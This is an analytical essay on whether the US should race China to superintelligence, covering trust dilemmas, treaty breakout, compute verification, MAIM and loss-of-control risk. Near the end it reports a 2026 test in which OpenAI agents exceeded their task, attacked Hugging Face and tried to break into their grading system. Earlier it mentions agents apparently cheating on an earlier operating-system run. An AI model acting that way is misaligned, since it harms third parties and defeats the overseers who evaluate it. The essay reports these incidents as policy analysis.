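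Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge an important exception to the diffusion argument. An attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI to cause harm, so in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* they rely on resilience, meaning defences spread throughout society, to deal with misuse. A state that wanted to hack a rival would also skip much of the slow process of adoption. Aschenbrenner describes this route when he says that mere months could be decisive. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reply to his economic claims but a weaker one to this scenario, because whether hacking alone could disarm a nuclear power doesn't depend on how quickly offices and factories adopt AI.

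Aschenbrenner also expects AI systems that can replace a remote worker, which would speed up adoption because employers wouldn't need to redesign much of their work around them. Robots, weapons and factories would still take longer, as would persuading generals to trust them.

### How far ahead the US is

In 2024 Aschenbrenner noted that Yi-Large, a Chinese model, had reached about the level of GPT-4 on a public ranking of chatbots more than a year after GPT-4 came out. Wildeford and Delaney later put the gap at about six months, and Scher described it as a couple of months. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities "within months", and used this to argue against trying to keep AI out of rivals' hands.

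At ten times the usual pace, a lead of two to six months equals two to five years of ordinary progress, far short of the Gulf War gap. So the argument for a decisive American lead holds only if the lead grows, progress speeds up by much more than ten times, or a small gap is enough.

These estimates may miss part of the gap. A ranking of released chatbots leaves out models that companies keep to themselves and how many copies of a model each country can run. If the US and China had equally good models but the US had ten times as many chips, it could run ten times as many automated researchers. A country that is behind may also match existing models by copying published work, as Aschenbrenner says the makers of Yi's smaller models did with Meta's architecture, but copying does not help it overtake the leader.

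The faster training compute grows, the shorter the lead a fixed hardware advantage gives. Aschenbrenner thought that Huawei's chips were two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money. When the largest training runs grow 5x a year, that disadvantage equals about five to eight months of growth. If they grew only 2x a year, it would put China 12 to 19 months behind. A steep trend, which people often cite as a reason to expect a large lead, also lets a rival with more money or electricity make up a fixed disadvantage sooner.

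The speed-up matters as much as the length of the lead and is harder for outsiders to measure. In May 2026 Google claimed that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that the agents had apparently cheated in an earlier run. Google hadn't released the prompt, code or logs. Simple operating systems are also a common undergraduate project, so the agents could have relied on code they had seen in training.

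The reviewers nonetheless accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can make progress on some tasks for very long periods. That skill would help with AI research, but building a familiar kind of program doesn't show that agents can choose a promising experiment. Epoch AI tested models on its staff's own work and none met its standard for an employee, which also suggests that working autonomously for long periods isn't yet enough to do someone's job.

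Even a reliable figure for how much research AI performs wouldn't give the speed-up directly. If AI instantly did 80% of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and people took as long as before on the remaining 20%, research would go at most five times faster. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do at least 90% of the work. If experiments have to wait for chips, as Aschenbrenner accepts they might, that waiting time counts as part of what remains.

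### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence does give a decisive advantage, despite these doubts, racing would be extremely dangerous for the state that does it. They assume what a supporter of racing has to believe, without claiming that it is true.

Their first premise is that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. This requires a very fast jump in ability, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement or see the danger early enough to stop it. Superintelligence must also be able to defeat nuclear deterrence. Their second premise is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean, and care most about their own survival, a view that international relations scholars call defensive realism.

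The first danger is war, because a nuclear-armed state that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack before that happens. In a 1990 joint statement, the US and the Soviet Union aimed to remove incentives for a first strike by favouring weapons that would survive one. China and Russia might hope to keep an attack on American data centres limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. In one war game about a race to transformative AI, the players who were behind regularly went to war with the leader.

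Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the US might race without a serious risk of war, and reject all of them:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they wouldn't be racing, and the US would have lost its reason to race.
- The US might keep its progress secret. But rivals can watch electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
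- Its rivals might think they could still win. But then the race would have to be close, and the US would have no time to spare for safety.

The risk of theft makes secrecy an even less attractive solution. If China can steal American research, it can keep pace and the US gains little by racing, but if secrecy prevents the theft, China has more reason to attack.

The first of the three answers is hasty, because a government can race against a rival that it expects to join later. Aschenbrenner argues for this approach, and the evidence that Beijing hasn't yet made AGI a national goal fits his picture. The US could gain ground while China wasn't paying attention, but only if it did so quietly, and it has already announced its race for superintelligence on a government website.

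The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely it is, but they argue that the first premise makes it both worse and more likely. An AI system able to defeat every army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and the very fast progress needed for a decisive advantage would leave little time to develop new methods of control.

Even if the US avoided both dangers, a few people would control a system stronger than the rest of the government. They could use the advantage that let the US overpower China to carry out a coup and end democracy at home. A race would increase this risk because officials would build the system quickly and in secret. If the US had an independent 80% chance of avoiding each of the three dangers, its chance of avoiding all of them would be about 51%.

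### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma

Someone could accept all of this and still think a race is inevitable because the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman reply that it is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. The two games differ in how a state ranks the first two outcomes in this table. The trust dilemma figures are theirs, and the 12 in the last column is invented to show the difference.

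| Outcome for a state | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 10 | 10 |
| It races and the other holds back | 2 | 12 |
| Both states race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (12 instead of 10) or races (1 instead of 0). Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 10 if both held back. In a trust dilemma, a state does best by copying its rival, so mutual restraint is stable once each state expects the other to hold back. Mutual racing is also stable, so two states could end up racing only because neither trusts the other.

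How much a state needs to trust its rival depends on the value of racing alone. If that value is *x* and the rival holds back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth *xq* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is therefore better when *q* is greater than 1 ÷ (11 − *x*). With Katzke and Futerman's value of 2, a state needs to be only about 11% sure that its rival will hold back. If racing alone is worth 9, it has to be more than 50% sure. If racing alone is worth 10 or more, holding back is not the better choice even when the state is certain.

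Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect. This depends on the low value they give to winning alone, and another example in their paper implies something different. In that example, the US is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad. A government that cares only about national survival would build the system, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement would persuade it to stop only by reducing the chance that China builds the system to below 10%, so the US would need to be more than 90% sure that China wouldn't build it, instead of 11% sure.

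The main objection is that a government may prefer winning alone to mutual restraint. It may think the risks are small, as in this example, or it may want dominance for its own sake. Defensive realism assumes that governments don't have the second motive, but Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who hopes that democracies can use AI to turn their military superiority into an "eternal 1991". Someone who shares that hope would give winning alone a much higher value than 2.

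The risk of disaster needed to deter a government from racing depends on how much it values winning. Suppose it values winning alone twice as much as mutual restraint and gives disaster a value of zero. It will then prefer to race against a rival that holds back if it puts the total risk of disaster below 50%. If it values winning only 20% more than restraint, that limit falls to about 17%. Katzke and Futerman are right that the situation is a trust dilemma if the dangers are as severe as they think, but a government that disagrees about the dangers may prefer to race even if its rival holds back.

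### Whether a long lead escapes the trap

Aschenbrenner would probably agree that a close race is terrible, since he wants a long lead partly for safety. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against a close race, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest and a government can't stop without risking falling behind.

A long lead eases that pressure but increases the danger of war. A rival that is two years behind knows it will lose, so it has more reason to attack than one that is nearly level and may still hope to win. If the leader used its lead to slow down and reduce the risk of losing control of its system, it would also give the rival more time to notice, steal the research or attack.

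*The Manhattan Trap* doesn't refute the case for racing with a long lead, because its argument against such a race rests mainly on whether China or Russia would really attack, and its premises don't settle that. A state that puts survival first has good reason to fear American domination, but equally good reason to fear American retaliation, and a nuclear war would destroy it sooner. Katzke and Futerman admit that full American retaliation would be as great a threat as an American superintelligence, but they think a rival might still gamble on a limited attack. That is plausible, but a rival might also wait too long because it hopes to catch up.

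Supporters of racing can't easily answer this objection by doubting its first premise, though. If Kapoor, Narayanan and Ding are right that capability turns into power slowly, that gives China much less reason to attack but also weakens the US's reason to race. The case for racing is strongest if a lead is large enough to matter but rivals don't expect it to ruin them.

Governments would also have trouble knowing whether they were in that range. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists the difficulty of seeing a rival cross a threshold among the clearest differences between AI and nuclear weapons. *AI and Arms Races*, an opinion piece from the think tank CEPA, asks how anyone would measure who is ahead. Rivals act on the lead they perceive, so China could attack to stop an American lead that was too small to be decisive, and an American government that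 believed it was two years ahead could stop development for safety and find it had only two months.

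## Whether an agreement could be verified and kept

Rival governments could stop guessing about each other's lead if they agreed on limits and let inspectors check compliance. Aschenbrenner thinks one government would cheat because the reward would be too large to resist.

### The breakout argument

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", partly because of timing. He argues that governments will take the dangers of AGI seriously only when they believe it is close, and by then they will also believe that the first state to build it could gain a permanent lead. Washington and Beijing would therefore be ready to negotiate just when each had the most to gain by cheating. He calls the danger "breakout", in which a state that has agreed to hold back races to superintelligence and, if it succeeds, becomes too strong for anyone to punish.

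The danger of an agreement depends on how much a country could gain by cheating. After the cuts of the 1980s, a few hundred secret warheads would have made little difference between superpowers that still had thousands each. Because AI is changing so fast, Aschenbrenner expects an AI agreement to be more like near-total disarmament, in which a small hidden arsenal would beat everyone else's.

The more a state stands to gain by cheating, the more likely inspections must be to get it stopped in time. Suppose a state that cheats gains *G* if it isn't stopped in time and loses *P* if it is. If the chance of being stopped is *d*, cheating is worthwhile when *d* is below *G* ÷ (*G* + *P*). If a few hundred extra warheads are worth a tenth of the penalty, a chance of just over 9% is enough to deter cheating. If superintelligence is worth ten times the penalty, the chance has to be above about 91%.

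Aschenbrenner also cites a study of past agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which disarmament during rapid change made relations less stable. The treaty limited the battleships of the US, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Their navies turned to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the treaty lapsed two years later.

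This example supports his claim about instability better than his claim about breakout. Battleships take years to build in shipyards that foreigners can watch, and the limits lasted for more than a decade. They ended because Japan openly rejected them, which better inspections wouldn't have prevented.

He also compares an AI agreement to climate treaties, which have disappointed even though he thinks the climate is a far easier problem. But those treaties have to change how billions of people travel and heat their homes, while an agreement on frontier AI might need to cover only five to ten companies. His own plan would also need inspectors, because after an American victory the losing states would have to prove that they had given up their superintelligence projects. American military power would enforce the rules.

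### Why large training runs are hard to hide

Belfield argues that the equipment for frontier AI comes from fewer manufacturers than the equipment for nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of states that coordinates controls on nuclear exports, lists goods with both civilian and military uses. Each has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only 1 to 3. A government could therefore find out who was buying the best chips by persuading a few firms to cooperate.

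The data centres are also easy to notice. Belfield estimates that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Frontier runs last months, and a company can do only one or two a year because each takes up much of its computing power.

An agreement is safe only if the other parties can notice a violation and respond before the violator succeeds. Arms control experts call the period between a state's decision to cheat and its success the breakout time. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, was meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

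The breakout time for a training run depends mostly on how many chips the state already has. Running at full speed, 100,000 H100s would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days, and a million would need 12 days. Real runs take longer because chips often wait for data, and the developer would still have to refine and deploy the model. But a state that legally owned a million chips for ordinary AI services could start a forbidden run without smuggling or building anything.

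### How inspectors would check

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would begin with a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique number. The registry would track owners much as Hendrycks and his co-authors propose, and auditors could pick numbers at random and ask to see the chips. A registry is easiest to start at the factory, because few companies make the chips.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. Under Belfield's plan for domestic regulation, companies would tell the government about large data centres, frontier training runs and big jobs for foreign cloud customers. The largest data centres would send auditors ongoing, anonymised usage reports. Auditors might also visit these centres, check the chips for tampering and compare their findings with the reports.

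An auditor could check these reports without seeing a company's secrets by sending a cryptographic challenge, a small puzzle, to randomly chosen chips. If a chip answers late, it may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the calculation.

Random checks can catch fairly small violations. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 idle chips and secretly uses 1% of them. If auditors challenge 300 chips, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that is busy. They would have to repeat the test often, because at full speed those 1,000 chips could reach the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under 12 days.

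The method works less well on chips that the operator says are busy. A late answer doesn't show whether the chip is training a new model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need other evidence, such as records of the work or the heavy traffic between chips that large training runs usually require.

Mechanisms inside the chips could provide some of that evidence. A chip might report its location, or record its work in a secure enclave, a protected area that its owner can't easily alter. But the MIRI researchers estimate that mechanisms able to resist a capable state are two to five years away. Beijing would also have to trust that an American-designed mechanism did nothing else, such as shut down Chinese data centres in a crisis.

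Governments can monitor power use and construction without anyone's permission. Satellites can photograph large buildings, cooling equipment and new power lines, and electricity records can show unusual demand. These methods can verify some compute limits much better than others. The first three rows of the table are estimates scaled from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts to train, assuming the same chips and training time.

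| Training run | Approximate power |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI limit | 0.7 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 68 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP, Aguirre's limit | 675 megawatts |
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with the longer run and better chips that Epoch AI expected by 2030 | 6,000 megawatts |

A training run at Aguirre's limit would need as much electricity as a city, while one at the MIRI limit would need about as much as a few large supermarkets. Satellites would not pick out the smaller run, so the MIRI treaty relies on tracking chips and inspecting sites.

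### What inspectors could miss

Inspections of declared sites can miss a hidden one. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while international inspectors regularly visited the facilities it had declared. A chip registry could reveal a hidden data centre if the chips there were missing from their registered locations, but it wouldn't reveal chips that had never been registered. Those would include chips sold before the registry began and any that a government made for itself.

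This matters because China is trying to make its own chips. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, while it built up its own industry. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes his estimate that China is probably many years behind. If he is right, the registry would cover most of the best chips for some time. But if Beijing doesn't want American chips, Washington can't use them to secure its cooperation, as Belfield hopes it can. Low orders for the H200 are weak evidence of this, since Beijing might want Nvidia's best chips much more.

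Chinese organisations can get around chip controls without smuggling by renting computing power in data centres outside China, so a registry could accurately record where a chip is and who owns it without showing who is using it. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on both these rentals and direct sales. An agreement on training would need similar reporting from cloud companies in every country that has large data centres.

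A developer could also spread one run over many sites. If a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needed 675 megawatts, 25 sites could each supply 27 megawatts, and none would look larger than the site that trained Llama. Epoch AI's highest estimate for 2030 was for a distributed run, so this approach is part of the mainstream forecast. The sites would have to exchange a great deal of data, which inspectors with access to the cables between them might notice. Alternatively, a developer could take three times as long and use a third of the power.

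Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that verification has historically worked when a forbidden activity was easy to distinguish from civilian ones and not deeply integrated into the economy. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions.

That would be true of a dedicated military project in the desert. But companies now build the largest clusters to sell ordinary products, and a model trained to write commercial software also gets better at AI research. Inspectors would therefore struggle to judge a project's purpose. A compute cap avoids this problem by forbidding every run above a certain size, whatever its purpose, but it also stops useful projects.

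### How the forecast helps and hurts verification

The compute trend helps inspectors as long as the most dangerous systems need the largest clusters, because those clusters are becoming easier to find. But algorithmic progress makes inspection harder. If algorithms improve 3x a year, after five years a developer would need only 1/243 as much compute to match a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. On the same chips, that would take less than 3 megawatts instead of 675.

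AI would then resemble biological weapons more than battleships. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then ran a huge secret programme to make them. The convention had no inspectors, but the equipment was also easier to hide than a shipyard and had legitimate uses in medicine.

More chips also shorten the breakout time. Suppose a country owns enough chips to perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days, and its stock grows 2.5x a year, the recent growth rate for the computing power of chips sold. Two years later, it could do the same computation in 19 days. Inspectors would have little time to act, even if they knew exactly where the chips were. Limiting the size of each data centre would help, because connecting many small ones would take longer.

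A strict cap also rewards cheating, which is the problem Aschenbrenner sees in near-total disarmament. If everyone else obeys a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a state that secretly does a 10²⁶ FLOP training run has a hundredfold advantage. At his rate of one order of magnitude of effective compute a year, that equals two years of progress, the lead he wants for the United States. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same run would be legal and give no advantage over a rival training at the limit.

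This comparison leaves out a safety advantage of the strict cap, which keeps everyone further from superintelligence. A state that broke it once would probably still need several larger runs to get there, and each would be easier to detect. A looser cap makes a small violation less rewarding, but a state that breaks it starts much closer to the dangerous systems.

### What MAIM needs to see

Deterrence by sabotage requires much of the same information as treaty inspection. A government can't stop a rival's project before it becomes dangerous unless it knows how far along the project is. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, called this an observability problem for MAIM. States have a poor view of each other's AI development, and a sudden jump in ability might surprise them.

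MAIM's main red line is harder to monitor than a compute cap. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to deter research that AI systems carry out without people. From outside, a data centre running such research may look the same as one answering customers' questions. A rival would have to learn what the systems were working on and how much people were directing them, by hacking the laboratory, recruiting someone inside or getting permission to inspect.

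An invented example shows why mistakes are likely. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has crossed the line, and that spies would detect a real crossing 90% of the time but raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there was none. If the alarm sounded, the chance that the rival had crossed the line would be only about 32%. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1%, that chance would rise to about 83%.

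A government responding to a doubtful alarm could ask for an inspection under a treaty, but under MAIM without inspections it would have to choose between sabotage and waiting for better intelligence. False alarms are therefore more dangerous under MAIM, and good information is more important.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to both Arnold and the RAND commentators that the danger comes from the race, not from MAIM. They distinguish a minimal MAIM, which needs no new treaty, from more stable versions with verification and enforcement. They expect MAIM to hold for some years while states build something more dependable. Location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres could eventually supplement spying and sabotage. They describe research on these methods as early but promising.

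The fear of sabotage might persuade governments to accept inspectors, as MAIM's proponents hope, but it wouldn't make the verification methods ready any sooner. Until tamper-resistant chips exist, a MAIM standoff would have to last despite the poor information that makes it dangerous.

### The US–China dialogue

In 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a new formal dialogue on AI, but so far they have discussed risks without agreeing on anything inspectors could check. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* dates the plan to May, around the time of Trump's state visit, and names misuse by terrorists and criminals as a shared worry. The Next Web reported that the two governments hadn't publicly agreed on what their "guardrails" would cover, and that the May meeting had produced no schedule or signed text.

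The United States and China went further in September, when Xi Jinping visited the White House. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The next exchange was due by November. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

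The administration also set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That seems to rule out an international agency with power over American laboratories, which both Belfield and the MIRI researchers propose. It would still allow a treaty in which the US and China inspected each other directly.

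Before Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, share good practice for testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* also lists the incident channel among the dialogue's aims. Sharing test methods could help inspectors later, because the two governments would need a common way to judge whether a model was dangerous.

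After Trump and Xi met, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, this was not in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how it would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much human involvement is enough.

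This promise would be hard to verify even with goodwill on both sides. An officer who approves every recommendation in two seconds is technically involved, and a foreign inspector can't easily watch a military command system at work. The promise also doesn't limit how powerful the AI can be. China's official account of the meeting was broader. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, the state news agency, that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

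Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". He gave no details, and WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that the trip mostly produced agreements to keep talking. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Bessent said that American labs needed to keep their lead.

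These events fit Aschenbrenner's prediction that governments will keep competing even as they become aware of the risks. They also fit the first stage of the MIRI researchers' route to a treaty, which begins with joint declarations and adds notice of large training runs only later. By December neither government had publicly offered to give such notice. Giving it would test their intentions better than another declaration, because each could check at least the other's largest runs against satellite images.

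The Cold War is a more hopeful comparison. Some people have likened the AI incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Within weeks of that agreement, the US, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections, and went on testing underground for decades. The first limits on the superpowers' strategic arsenals came in 1972.

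An AI agreement that followed the same pattern would cover only training runs large enough to detect from outside. Aguirre's cap would fit it much better than the MIRI limit. Such an agreement could begin with fewer inspectors and less trust, but developers could keep improving their smaller models, as the nuclear powers kept improving their weapons through underground tests.

### The White House accord

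Washington's main domestic measure is the voluntary accord of September 2026, under which six companies promised to monitor their own models and hire outside auditors. It resembles the first layer of Belfield's scheme, in which a government learns what companies on its own territory are doing before it tries to reassure anyone else. But a company can leave the accord if it thinks a competitor is getting ahead, whereas Belfield would make the reports compulsory and let the government deny advanced chips to a company that refused.

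The companies will also choose and pay their auditors. Financial auditors work under the same arrangement, but they have legal duties and can face penalties for approving false accounts. Even strict audits won't reassure Beijing unless Chinese officials can see the evidence or trust the people who collected it. A foreign government would also want to know about any military projects, and a voluntary agreement with companies would be poorly suited to revealing them.

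The accord could still help a later treaty if its auditors find a way to confirm how a company uses its computing power without exposing the company's secrets, because inspectors from another country could adopt the method.

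## How likely loss of control is and how much risk is acceptable

A government has more reason to let in foreign inspectors if it thinks a race could end with nobody in control of the winner's AI. Its decision depends both on how likely a fast-moving developer is to lose control of its systems and on how much of that risk a state should accept to avoid defeat. People often conflate these two questions. Two officials could both put the chance of losing control at 10% and still disagree about racing because one fears defeat more.

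### What the estimates assume

Aschenbrenner thinks that nobody yet knows how to reliably control AI systems much smarter than people, but that researchers can solve the problem. Developers now train models partly by having people rate their answers, and that stops working once people can't judge the answers. He writes that things could easily go wrong during a rapid intelligence explosion, and that failure could easily be catastrophic. His optimism depends on whoever leads in AI having time to stop and check, which is one reason he wants a long lead.

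Hendrycks and colleagues call loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people start a recursion at full speed with today's best safeguards. A developer has to control the first step before it can control the rest, and the safeguards on current models are only partly reliable. Engineers usually make a technology safe by testing it, watching it fail and trying again, but nobody can test the later stages of a recursion at scale without risking loss of control. A developer that lost control might be unable to return to a safer version. The systems would also keep changing, so a control method that worked on one generation might fail on the next.

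They describe two other ways to lose control, neither of which requires a recursion. One person could release a capable AI agent without safeguards and tell it to survive and spread. Or people could gradually hand over authority to AI, because companies and armies that rely on it outperform those that don't, until switching the systems off would wreck the economy. A long American lead wouldn't prevent either, because someone could steal a model from the leader and companies would still compete with one another.

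The MIRI researchers are the most pessimistic and expect the first superintelligence to kill everyone. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. A system with the wrong goal could pursue it better if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off, so it would have a reason to take control as soon as it could. Slowing down a little doesn't help much if nobody knows how to give a system the right goals.

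Someone could agree with both Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks, since Aschenbrenner has in mind a developer with time to spare and Hendrycks describes research at full speed without people. MIRI's view is harder to combine with Aschenbrenner's because MIRI's applies to careful developers too. No one has built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases that could settle the matter.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea of a fixed probability, and he thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

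In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He agrees that carelessness can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But it doesn't follow that careful work would be enough for a superintelligence, and the MIRI researchers deny that it would.

### Compton's limit and the risks of a race

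Before the first atomic test in 1945, some Manhattan Project scientists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how much risk was acceptable, and Compton set the limit at three in a million. The calculated risk was below that, so the test went ahead.

They contrast this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the Soviet Union was worse than risking nuclear war. Similar reasoning in an AI race could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times Compton's limit. Several rivals might take the same gamble. If three each ran an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one lost control would be about 27%. A loss of control would also harm countries that had never built any AI.

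Compton's limit is easier to keep when waiting does little harm, and Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test. Suppose a state is certain to win if it races and keeps control, and certain to lose if it holds back. If defeat would be 90% as good as victory and losing control would be worth nothing, the state does better on average by racing whenever the risk of losing control is below 10%. The acceptable risk would fall to Compton's limit only if the state thought defeat was 99.9997% as good as victory. If defeat were still 90% as good as victory, but holding back brought only an even chance of defeat and otherwise turned out as well as winning, the acceptable risk would be 5%. A treaty or a secure lead that makes restraint less dangerous can therefore make a government more cautious without changing its values.

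Some people who want a slower pace would still allow far more risk than Compton did. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* prefers a legal limit on the risk itself, enforced by outside assessors, such as a requirement that companies incur less than 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under that limit would run a total risk of about 11% over a year and 21% over two. The project admits that this policy would take more time to prepare and might be hard to carry out well. Assessors would also need to tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk, and nobody has shown how to do that.

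### The tests that went wrong in 2026

In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task during a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to the task, with some agents sacrificing themselves for the group's success. They also tried to break into the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

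He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident is evidence for the faults, but the timeframe depends on his forecast of how quickly capabilities will grow.

Supporters of a race can answer that the harm was small, and that a better-run laboratory would have contained the agents. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto writes that the year's hacks might show that the technology is uncontrollable or might show "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence", and treats the difference as irrelevant to his point. The difference does matter to the choice of policy. If negligence explains the hacks, outside inspectors and stronger containment would prevent most of them, and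 a well-guarded national project might be safer than today's companies. If the agents' goals were at fault, containment would only work until more capable agents found a way around it. Both explanations could be partly right.

The incidents support one of Hendrycks's reasons for pessimism, that safeguards on current models are unreliable. They're weaker evidence that a superintelligence would seize power, since breaking into a grading system is a way to do well on a test. They also can't have changed many minds at MIRI, whose researchers already expected disaster.

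Outsiders depend heavily on what the companies disclose. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models, but a company has a conflict of interest when it rates its own product. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they can report incidents and check how a model is trained as well as how it performs when finished.

### The employees' letter

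More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, according to IFP, a policy institute that has drawn up recommendations in response. Fortune (2026) reports that the signers ask Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI, but don't yet ask any company to slow down. They single out systems that design their successors faster than anyone can understand or control. Peter Wildeford, the critic of MAIM, told Fortune that many of the signers he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

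People with very different estimates of the risk could sign a letter like that, because it commits them only to the view that the risk might one day be too high. OpenAI could agree with it as a company. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's statement that AI development may at some point speed up so much that the world will need to pace it.

Two OpenAI researchers went further, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leo Gao compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown. Alex Zhao warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, the danger Hendrycks and his co-authors had described. Besides fear of China, governments face economic pressure. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market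 now depends on optimism about AI, so a slowdown could cost voters a lot of money.

### Which premise Amodei changed

Amodei used to draw a different lesson from rapid progress. In his October 2024 essay, where he hoped for an "eternal 1991", he wanted democracies to get ahead in AI and keep advanced chips from their rivals. In January 2025 he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, made the case to the incoming administration in the Wall Street Journal. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) forecasts AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027 and calls for strong export controls.

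He explained the connection a few weeks later in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. He compared powerful AI to a new country of 10 million people, each Nobel-level in every field, which would speed up science and the economy and help with intelligence work and drone swarms. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reports from the same interview that he wanted export controls to preserve a two-year lead, part of which could be spent on safety. He feared that if the two countries were level, nothing would stop either from pushing ahead. He took the arguments about existential danger seriously, but didn't think they were strong enough to make two rival superpowers stop.

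In September 2026 Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. His forecast of what AI would be able to do had hardly changed, since he had expected Nobel-level systems by 2027 all along. But he says AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build the next generation. Earlier that year he had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

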